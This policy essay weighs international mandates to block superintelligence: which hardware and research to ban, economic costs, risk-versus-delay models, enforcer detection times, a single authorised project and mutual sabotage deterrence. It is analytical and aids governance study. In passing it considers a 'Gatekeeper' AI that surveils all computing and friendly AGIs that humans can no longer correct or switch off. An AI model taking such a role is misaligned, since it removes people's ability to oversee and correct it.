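Large clusters of ordinary processors belong in the first group because they already exist and a project could switch to them as soon as GPUs became unavailable. The case against including them is that almost everyone who runs such a cluster uses it harmlessly, and that training on one takes more energy and effort. An enforcer could limit the burden by inspecting only clusters whose combined speed is above the threshold for AI chips. But the fastest processors have a quarter of the speed of an H100, so 64 of them would reach the 16-chip threshold, and many companies and universities would still be affected.

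Whether to restrict experimental chips is harder to decide. No company depends on them for large-scale AI training yet, so restricting them now would do less economic damage than restricting them after an industry has grown up around them. But most prototypes will probably fail, and some could reduce the energy that ordinary computing uses. Counting any large system by its speed, whatever chips it uses, closes the immediate gap without banning the research. The MIRI draft goes further and restricts advances in AI chips.

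The strongest argument for restricting brain mapping now is that a published discovery cannot be withdrawn, and with fewer than 500 people in the field, a restriction would be relatively easy to enforce. But the same maps may help doctors understand brain diseases, and nobody yet knows how to work out a brain's function from its wiring. A reasonable warning sign would be a mouse emulation that correctly predicts behaviour in situations its makers did not use to build it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a mouse emulation to prompt very large investments in human ones, so an enforcer should decide its response before then. That sign could still come too late for AI based on brain maps, because researchers might extract a useful learning method from a small piece of cortex. Inspectors would also have to watch for AI developers who hire neuroscientists or test brain-inspired training methods.

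The enforcer can wait longest before blocking human enhancement. A child selected as an embryo in 2027 would be about 25 in 2053, and by then the enforcer would have seen decades of test results. Banning embryo selection now would mean policing parents' reproductive choices to prevent a gain of a few IQ points. The case for acting early is that many rounds of selection in a laboratory could produce a much larger change in a single generation of children. Even then, the children would need twenty years or more to grow up, which would give the enforcer far more warning than it could expect from any project that uses computers.

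## What the restrictions would cost the economy and science

Each additional route to superintelligence that an enforcer closes also stops some useful work. The least disruptive mandate would prevent companies from training larger AI models but let everyone keep using the existing ones. The most disruptive would remove computers that hospitals, banks and weather services depend on.

### The sums at stake in 2026

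Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly in chips and data centers, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). NVIDIA reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, more than twice the figure a year earlier. The two figures overlap, because the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's data-center revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware).

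None of these figures measures what society would lose. Investment is money that companies spend now in the hope of later benefits. If they cancelled a data center, the builders, electricity and factory capacity could eventually serve other purposes. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in, so stopping the investment would at first improve their finances.

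Share prices are also a poor measure. The four companies' market value fell by almost $900 billion after they published their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. No customer lost a service as a result. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so adding a fall in share prices to the lost future output counts part of the same loss twice.

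A sudden stop could still cause a recession. The planned investment equals about 2% of American GDP, although some of the money goes to other countries. American housebuilding fell by about 4% of GDP between 2006 and 2010, which contributed to a severe recession. Governments could reduce the economic damage by phasing in the restrictions, but companies would then have time to finish the training runs that the restrictions are meant to prevent.

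Estimates of AI's contribution to growth depend on whether they count investment or the gains from using AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software, some of it unrelated to AI, accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. He thought that without the AI boom, other sectors might have replaced about half of this growth. Estimates of the gains from using AI vary widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain in American productivity at no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, while Goldman Sachs had estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over a similar period.

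### Four levels of restriction

The table treats each restriction separately and assumes that it lasts ten years. The percentages are rough estimates, which the text below explains.

| Restriction | Lost at once | Lost over ten years | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop large training runs | Much of the planned investment, but little output | Whatever better models would have added, from almost nothing to more than half of potential output | AI companies and their investors, then people whom better AI would have helped |
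| Stop making AI chips | About $430 billion a year in Nvidia sales | Most existing AI services as well, once the chips wear out | Chipmakers and their suppliers, then everyone who uses AI |
| Stop improving all advanced chips | Research jobs and orders for new machines | Perhaps 6% of yearly output by the tenth year | Almost everyone, since most industries use computers |
| Remove installed hardware | AI services, and much else if ordinary servers go too | The same services for as long as the ban lasts, plus research that needs fast computers | AI users, scientists and, in the broadest version, the whole economy |

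If the mandate stopped only large training runs, companies could use their training chips to serve customers instead, and AI services might become cheaper. Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs mainly estimated the gains from economy-wide use of AI roughly as capable as 2023 models. Companies could still make most of those gains with 2026 models.

The loss over ten years therefore depends on what better models would have done. If they had raised annual growth from 2% to 10%, the economy after a decade would have been more than twice as large as at 2%. But growth that fast would probably require AI that could replace human researchers, which is close to what a blocking mandate is meant to prevent, so the largest possible loss is hard to separate from the danger.

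A ban on making AI chips would hurt suppliers sooner. By the end of October, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, and the latest increase in those commitments came mainly from multi-year memory contracts. Memory makers in South Korea and the United States could lose much of that business, as could TSMC in Taiwan. Nvidia's shareholders would also lose heavily, because the company made a $65.3 billion profit on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

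AI users would notice the ban later. If the world's stock of AI chips had tripled every year and each chip lasted exactly five years, two thirds of the stock would be less than a year old when production stopped. Those chips would still be working four years later, but all of them would fail within another year. A chip ban would therefore end most use of existing models after about five years, unless owners kept their chips running for longer. The MIRI draft avoids this loss by letting members replace old chips, provided that inspectors can monitor the factories.

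### What better computers have contributed elsewhere

A freeze on all advanced chips would let factories go on making the designs of 2026, so people could still replace their phones and laptops. The cost would come from improvements that never arrived. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how much such improvements had mattered in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they collected records of performance and computing power, and fitted the line

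Y = a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(C)

where Y is performance, C is computing power and b is the improvement that comes with ten times as much computing. Computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. Because performance rises with the logarithm of C, steady progress requires computing power to keep multiplying.

The average error in three-day temperature forecasts by NOAA, the American government's forecasting agency, fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing was associated with an improvement of a third of a degree. NOAA's computing power grew by 48.2% a year, and ten more years at that rate would multiply it about fiftyfold and reduce the error by almost 0.6 degrees. A freeze might not prevent all of this improvement, because NOAA could buy more chips of the same kind, but each tenfold increase would cost roughly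 ten times as much. Forecasters would also like models that divide the atmosphere into one-kilometre squares, which need 2,000 times as much computing and would take 19 years to reach at NOAA's past rate of growth.

Thompson and his co-authors cite an estimate that these forecasts are worth about $31.5 billion a year to the American economy. Satellites and forecasting methods also improved during the same decades, so the fitted line may overstate the effect of computing. The researchers answer that forecasters' experiments show more computing improves predictions. Those experiments are good evidence that computing helps, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the effect.

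Predicting the shape a protein folds into helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs. Using ten times as much computing was associated with a gain of 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. But of around 200 papers reviewed, only five gave enough information to estimate computing power. Two of those describe versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which also introduced better methods.

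The result for oil exploration is the weakest. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in BP's success rate in offshore exploratory drilling, after the team adjusted for the depletion of easy sites. The other three oil companies had too little data or unreliable data. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. By this estimate, that growth should have added 228 percentage points to its success rate, and depletion should have subtracted 294. A success rate cannot change by more than 100 percentage points, so the estimate is more useful for describing BP's data than for predicting the effect of a freeze. It does support the more modest claim that oil companies use computers to avoid drilling expensive dry wells.

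Economy-wide evidence is more useful for estimating the total cost. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that information technology accounts for more than a third of all productivity growth since 1974, and for nearly all the growth in one broad measure of productivity in the late 1990s. If American productivity would otherwise grow by 2% a year, and a freeze removed a third of that growth, output would be about 6% lower after ten years, or around $2 trillion a year at the economy's present size.

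This calculation probably overstates the loss, because people would still write better software and find new uses for existing chips. Progress in chips has also been slowing, so some of the loss would happen anyway. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that computers would have mattered no more in the next decade than in the past five decades.

### Removing the machines

If governments removed every AI chip, users would lose today's AI services immediately. Replacing the hardware would cost about $1 trillion, if it amounts to 34 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each. This estimate is too high for newer chips, which deliver the same speed for less money. The owners have already paid for the hardware, so the continuing loss is the work the chips would have done. That work includes research in physics, climate science and chemistry, since many of the fastest scientific supercomputers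 use GPUs.

An enforcer that also removed ordinary servers would do far more damage. Amazon's cloud business sold $46 billion of services in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua, and customers use such services for payrolls, medical records and online payments as well as AI. Many could not go back to paper quickly. The sales figure understates what these services are worth, because a company may pay little for a database it cannot operate without.

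Scher and colleagues estimate that removing the AI chips and their supply chain would give other states perhaps a decade to stop a violator. They still chose to let existing chips keep running, because they wanted to preserve safe uses of AI and thought inspections could make up for the shorter warning.

### Medical and scientific AI

Exceptions for particular uses could preserve a lot of valuable AI. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took roughly 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, too little to require even a report under the MIRI draft. In 2020, MIT researchers trained a small network on about 2,300 molecules and used it to find halicin, an antibiotic that kills several drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.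 A mandate that bans only large training runs would not prevent any of this work.

Some specialised models would need an explicit exception. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, slightly more than the draft's limit. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein very different from any found in nature. The treaty's technical body could allow a similar training run, but either the United States or China could veto it, and each might worry that a protein model would help the other make biological weapons.

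An exception for medicine would not let tools that rely on general-purpose AI keep improving. Google's AI co-scientist, released in 2025, uses its Gemini models to read papers and suggest hypotheses. In one test on how certain genes spread between species of bacteria, it proposed the same explanation that a team in London had reached but not yet published. Under a halt on training, scientists could keep using the existing version but would not get a better one based on a more capable Gemini.

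Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, is harder still to exempt. It uses Gemini to write and improve programs, and it found a way to multiply certain small matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An official who approved it for mathematics would also be approving a tool for AI research.

### The case that a 10% risk outweighs the costs

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end America's technological lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this. They compare AI with fields such as nuclear power, where governments impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They base the 10% figure partly on a 2023 survey of researchers who publish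 at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI surpasses people at all tasks.

In purely financial terms, a standard economic calculation supports the restrictions. American economists often value a statistical life at about $10 million, based partly on the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. At that rate, avoiding a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million to each person, or 25 years of average American consumption. Americans could not all spend that much, and the method suits small risks better than large ones. But avoiding even a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, far more than a freeze on all advanced chips would cost each American in a year.

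The calculation leaves out the possibility that the same technology could make people much richer or save their lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, includes both. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of extinction. People should continue as long as

g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today. If g is 10% and δ is 2%, the right-hand side is 12%, and people should stop immediately. If δ is 1%, it is only 6%, and they should continue until they are so rich that v has risen to 10.

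In Jones's model, how long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ. When γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years. They then have a one-in-three chance of extinction and, if they survive, consume 55 times as much. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction and only 57% more consumption. Jones chose the values of δ, the yearly risk of extinction from using the AI, purely as illustrations.

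His second model treats extinction as a single risk that people take when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, a 10% risk is too high even for infinite wealth, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more. This agrees with Scher and colleagues. But if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a 10% risk becomes acceptable in every row, because in this model longer lives do not lose their value as extra consumption does.

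The second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones points out that it may be better to wait while researchers reduce the danger. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include a pause. After correcting an error in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was optimal under some assumptions.

### Lives lost through delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

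Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it immediately would increase average life expectancy unless the risk of extinction was above 97%. This result depends on the enormous medical benefit. If people gained only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Most people would also refuse a gamble that would probably kill them, however long they might live if they won, and Bostrom's later models allow for this.

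Those models also include the option of delaying launch while safety improves. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and achieves little if it is very slow. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are comfortable and healthy. Many of the people who would lose most from a halt would therefore have the least influence over it.

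These conclusions rest on counting only people already alive. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors could change the answer. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

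A halt would lead to fewer deaths if its enforcer allowed specialised medical AI. Bostrom calculates that if people expected other research to slow ageing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence, since most people alive today could still expect to see it. Allowing medical AI would therefore weaken one of the main arguments against the halt.

### A ten-year halt in numbers

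Suppose the choice is between building a superintelligence today and building it after a ten-year halt. There are N = 8 billion people, and D = 620 million will die during the halt. The risk of extinction is p today and q after the halt. If a successful superintelligence would prevent all the ordinary deaths, the halt saves lives when

D + q × (N − D) < p × N.

If building now carries a 10% risk (p), it leads to 800 million expected deaths. The halt does better only if it reduces the risk (q) to below 2.4%. If prompt success would prevent only half of the 620 million deaths, which seems more realistic because new treatments take a long time to reach everyone, q only has to be below 6.2%.

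Counting future people makes the halt easier to justify. About 130 million babies are born each year, so extinction would prevent about 13 billion births over the next century. If those lives count equally, and we again assume that success would prevent all the ordinary deaths, q has to be below 7.3%. Anyone who also counts people born in later centuries will accept an even smaller reduction in risk.

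Lost output has less effect on the result. If a halt gradually reduced output by 6%, the average loss over the decade would be 3%, or 0.3 years of consumption per person. Jones values a year of life at six years' consumption, so this loss would be equivalent to about 10 million deaths worldwide, if each death takes away 40 years of life. Even giving up growth of 10% a year would be equivalent to no more than about 190 million deaths.

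The result depends mainly on how much the halt lowers the risk. If ten years of research don't lower it at all (q equals p), the halt causes a net loss of life whatever the initial risk, even if future generations count. Scher and colleagues would stop before anyone builds an AGI, and hope that researchers can solve the alignment problem without one. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the first months after an AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, so he would often move quickly to that point and then pause. If he is right, research would be slowest during the years when an early halt does the most harm. But his pause would come too late if the first AGI were already too dangerous to study.

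## How the enforcer's speed and power change what must be forbidden

Bostrom would let developers come much closer to superintelligence than Scher and colleagues would before pausing. How close they can safely come depends partly on who has to stop them. An enforcer that can find and shut down a project within a week can permit work that a slower one must ban.

### The detection-and-response rule

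An activity can stay legal only if

R > D + S

where R is the time from that activity to superintelligence, D the time the enforcer needs to detect a violation and S the time it then needs to stop the project. D includes the time spent checking the evidence, and R has to be the time that the fastest plausible project would need. If the whole route takes T months, then at most the first

L = T − (D + S)

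months of work can stay legal.

Suppose the route takes 24 months, and the enforcer needs 11 months to detect a violation and 4 more to stop it. The first 9 months of work can stay legal, because a project that goes further still needs another 15 months, which is enough time for the enforcer to detect and stop it. Now suppose better methods shorten the route to 12 months. L falls from 9 to −3, so a project that starts in secret would finish three months before the enforcer could stop it. The enforcer would have to ban preparatory steps that projects take at least three months before they start, such as collecting the chips.

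For each month an enforcer cuts from the time it needs to detect or stop a rival project, it can allow another month of work, so better inspections can partly replace bans. But nobody knows how long a rival would need to build superintelligence, and an enforcer that overestimates that time will set its ban at a stage too late to stop the rival.

Average detection times are also misleading. If inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing a hidden project each month, they will take five months on average, but they need about 21 months to have a 99% chance of noticing it. Stopping the project takes another four months, for a total of 25. That is longer than the entire 24-month route, so no part of the route can stay legal.

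The ban also has to widen as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 24 months today will take only 15 months if it starts about five months from now. An enforcer that needs 15 months to respond could permit the first nine months of the run if it started today, but would have to ban the later, shorter run from the start.

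### A fast enforcer and a slow one

The table applies the rule to three enforcers. Their speeds are illustrative.

| Enforcer | Time to detect and stop | Where the ban begins on a 24-month route | Where it begins on a 12-month route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI | 2 days | 2 days before the end | 2 days before the end |
| Fast coalition | 6 months | After 18 months | After 6 months |
| Slow coalition | 15 months | After 9 months | 3 months before the start |

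The MIRI draft sets short deadlines so that a coalition can act quickly. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then orders an inspection at once, inspectors could be inside the suspected site about a week after the complaint. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before acting alone. But the deadlines start only after someone suspects a violation, and most of the time needed to detect one may pass before then.

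Stopping a determined state could take much longer. Except in emergencies, the draft requires sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before anyone attacks a data center. In the precedents it cites, enforcement took years. A UN commission began overseeing the destruction of Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, and the bombing campaign over Iraq's obstruction came in 1998. In Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed centrifuges in 2010, and Israeli and American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in 2025. Governments might move faster if they expected a superintelligence within months, but they would first have to agree that the evidence pointed to one.

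The draft shortens that argument by presuming that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so accusers don't have to prove what the developer intended. It also bans precursor steps, partly because nobody knows where the point of no return is.

A very capable AI such as Tegmark's Gatekeeper might wait until the last step of a rival project to intervene, which would let people do nearly all the research that a coalition would ban. But to notice that step within a day, the Gatekeeper would have to monitor almost every powerful computer, and even gaming cards if a few of them became enough for a dangerous project. Its surveillance might be broader than that of any government in history, even if it prohibited very little.

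The Gatekeeper therefore gives people more freedom to act but less privacy. How much privacy they lose by comparison varies, because a coalition's early bans also need surveillance, and the amount depends on which step they cover. Only a handful of plants make the most advanced AI chips, so a coalition can control that step by watching few people. Millions of people could break a ban on better training methods, perhaps more than could take the last step. An enforcer that wants to limit both prohibition and surveillance should look for a step that few people can take, even if it comes early.

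Late intervention also leaves less time if the enforcer fails. If a coalition stops projects 15 months short of superintelligence and then collapses, the world has about 15 months left. If the Gatekeeper intervened late and then broke down, dozens of projects might be two days from finishing. A cautious Gatekeeper would probably intervene earlier for this reason, or because it was unsure which step was the last.

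The Gatekeeper also has to be built before it can enforce anything. That rules it out for people who want to prevent superintelligence until they know how to make one safe, and leaves them with slower enforcers and broader bans.

### Lengthening the route or shortening the response

Destroying the world's AI chips and their supply chain would make the route to superintelligence much longer. If rebuilding took ten years, an enforcer that needs 15 months to respond could in principle ignore the first 105 months of the work. It could then allow more research than the MIRI draft does, as long as nobody found a method that needed few chips or none. But people would lose access to existing AI, so Scher and colleagues reject this option.

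They also mention ways to stop a project faster without destroying anything in advance. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep running. Governments could put important data centers in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. All three would cut the response time from months to perhaps days, but a government would have to accept that its rival could disable its AI industry.

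The draft instead requires a withdrawing state to give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or disable them under supervision, during its twelve months' notice. A state that wants to build superintelligence has little reason to comply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The notice period adds no protection against such a state, and the others would have to rely on force.

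### One authorised project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that one international institution should develop advanced AI while its members ban everyone else from doing so. They suggest limiting outside training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same limit as in the later MIRI draft, and expect to lower it as methods improve. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same institution with a global cap on compute, so that its researchers would not have to race anyone.

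The consortium would start by trying to build models no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. If it could not prove they were safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that safety research might go faster in many separate groups, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a possible compromise.

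Unlike a complete halt, such a project would give the enforcer a better estimate of T, because the project's researchers would learn how much work remained before superintelligence. They might also develop AI that finds violations faster.

However, anyone who stole the project's latest model would start close to superintelligence, and even a fast coalition might be too late to stop them. The project's research could also leak. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that methods for getting the same ability from smaller models could make the largest existing models much stronger. They therefore say the consortium should vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. They also propose isolated networks, background checks, monitoring of the scientists' private lives and a ban on scientists doing similar work after they leave.

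They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that such secrecy is possible, because the US military hid the project's nature from 1942 to 1946 while as many as 130,000 people worked on it. But the secrecy did not stop Soviet spies such as Klaus Fuchs. One such spy might be enough to defeat MAGIC, since copying a model's weights takes much less time than building a plutonium industry.

The plan for policing everyone else also looks weaker now. Cloud companies would refuse to run training above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring because the companies already track the size of their customers' runs. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI themselves, so they would be policing their own projects. In the long run, the proposal adds controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, similar to the hardware rules in the MIRI draft.

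### Threatening to sabotage rivals

A state could also try to stop rivals without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks, attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Each government would hold back because it expected this.

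MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a red line Hendrycks had suggested, the point at which rivals would attack, would come too late. He had proposed fully automated AI research, expecting the step from there to superintelligence to take months and be visible. MIRI replies that this step could go faster, and that the red line is the latest point at which anyone could possibly react. On a 24-month route to superintelligence, a red line three months from the end works only if rivals can detect the violation and stop the project within those three months.

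A developer could also approach the line gradually. MIRI expects the amount by which AI speeds up researchers to increase smoothly, so there might never be an obvious moment to attack. Rivals would have even less information than the developer about how close it was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing this is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges. According to MIRI, *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of attack will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but each rival would need information from inspecting the others before it could make its threat credible.

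Even a well-timed attack might not do enough damage. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A training run that lost 11% of its chips at the start would take about 13.5 months instead of 12. If the attackers corrupted the model instead, its developers could go back to an earlier saved version. Repeated attacks would work better. If they come every m months and each destroys d months of work, a project that needs T months will take roughly

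T × m / (m − d)

months. With an attack every four months that costs two months of work, a 12-month project takes 24 months. It never finishes if each attack destroys at least as much work as the project has done since the last one. But in the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and this slowed both without halting either.

States that cannot stop a project might threaten to punish its government more broadly, which is more likely to lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI may improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage becomes impossible, and that if projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes and be dangerously unstable. Wildeford is also sceptical of mutual sabotage in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

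Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. This is plausible, so governments may try sabotage whether or not it works well. Their willingness to try does not give them more time to detect or stop a project.

MIRI would keep deterrence but move the red line back to making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. Other countries can detect these activities more easily, and projects at this stage need longer to finish. But states would then be threatening to attack data centers that may have been meant for harmless uses. To avoid this, they would need to agree on which data centers are allowed, and the arrangement would start to resemble a treaty.

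### Whether a long block needs ever more control

None of these designs stops the route to superintelligence from getting shorter over time. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny, and refers readers to Matthew Barnett for more.

Barnett argues that an indefinite pause might not last more than a few decades without a global police state. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, this trend would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years, and better algorithms would shorten that time. Any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich. He compares the problem to tax havens, which persist even though most governments would gain from eliminating them. Preventing one country from defecting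 might require a world government, and perhaps a war to create it.

The comparison with tax havens is imperfect because a tax haven costs other countries revenue, whereas an unsafe superintelligence might kill their citizens. Governments that believed this would have a stronger reason to act. Barnett's price calculation also assumes that chips keep improving, which the MIRI draft's limits on chip research are meant to prevent. This objection does not refute his main point, because an enforcer can avoid adding controls every year only if it starts with broad ones, including controls on research.

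Barnett also expects temporary pauses to become permanent. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Governments might hesitate to lift an AI pause if nobody could prove that a new system was safe, or if developers had accumulated so many chips that AI would improve very suddenly once the pause ended. The MIRI draft's limit on chip production would reduce the second problem, though not the first.

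Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he does not think the evidence for such a catastrophe is strong enough. Someone who finds that evidence stronger could agree with him about all the downsides of the pause and still support it.

### Whether a safe AI would end the need for a block

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that well-behaved AGIs could protect the world from dangerous ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He considers better cybersecurity, global coordination and more resilient societies unlikely to solve these problems. The remaining options may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that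 humans can no longer correct or switch off.

If Byrnes is right, an enforcer should measure how far rival projects are from the first uncontrolled AGI, not from superintelligence. The ban may therefore have to start much earlier, because uncontrolled AGI may come well before superintelligence. The enforcer also couldn't stop blocking projects once somebody had built a safe AGI, because another developer might still build an unsafe one. The block would have to continue until defenders could reliably stop an unsafe AGI, which Byrnes thinks may require powers at least as drastic as the original mandate.

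### Pressure from inside the enforcer

People who control the only permitted project may also have reasons to hurry. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg imagines a group of enhanced humans who use a limited AI to remove every threat posed by rivals. The AI uploads them and gives them unlimited time to design a successor. A majority of the group can vote to launch the successor or to take away a member's vote.

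The newest and most capable members then discover that their enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away these members' votes. So the newest members persuade the group to launch an AI with a popular but poorly examined goal while they still have the power to influence its design. They take this gamble even though the group has removed all outside pressure.

This invented case has many convenient details, and Cederborg acknowledges that each makes it less likely. His second example is closer to ordinary politics. Suppose launching the successor requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum. If its supporters have 70% of the vote and lose one percentage point a year, they have a little over three years to act. They may launch before the design is ready, because they would lose the required majority if they waited too long.

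The MIRI draft would require both the United States and China to agree before the ban was lifted. Neither could launch early under the treaty without the other's consent, but either could keep the ban in force after the danger had passed. A government that expected to become weaker could still press for an early end to the ban, or leave the treaty.

### When the ban may end

The draft has no expiry date, though the Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They suggest lifting restrictions when researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for a superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. Governments might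 add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

These conditions partly define the "unlock" that Yudkowsky wanted, but they don't settle the hardest question, which is whether methods that worked on weaker systems would also work on a superintelligence. Because the treaty forbids stronger systems, researchers could not be sure of this until somebody built one. The monitored project would presumably have to approach that point in small steps and be able to stop after each one.

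The ban might also have to end before anyone meets the conditions. Scher and colleagues say that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. In a simple version of this choice, let q be the risk of extinction if the authorised project launches now, Δ the amount by which another year of research would reduce that risk, and h the chance that a secret project succeeds during the year. If a secret superintelligence would certainly be fatal, waiting improves the chance of survival only when

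Δ > h × (1 − q) / (1 − h).

With q at 10% and h at 1%, another year of research has to reduce the risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points. That might be easy early in a halt. Later, the easier safety problems may already be solved, and better methods may make secret projects more likely to succeed. The enforcer can then justify a longer halt only by lowering h, which means finding projects sooner, stopping them faster or banning earlier steps.
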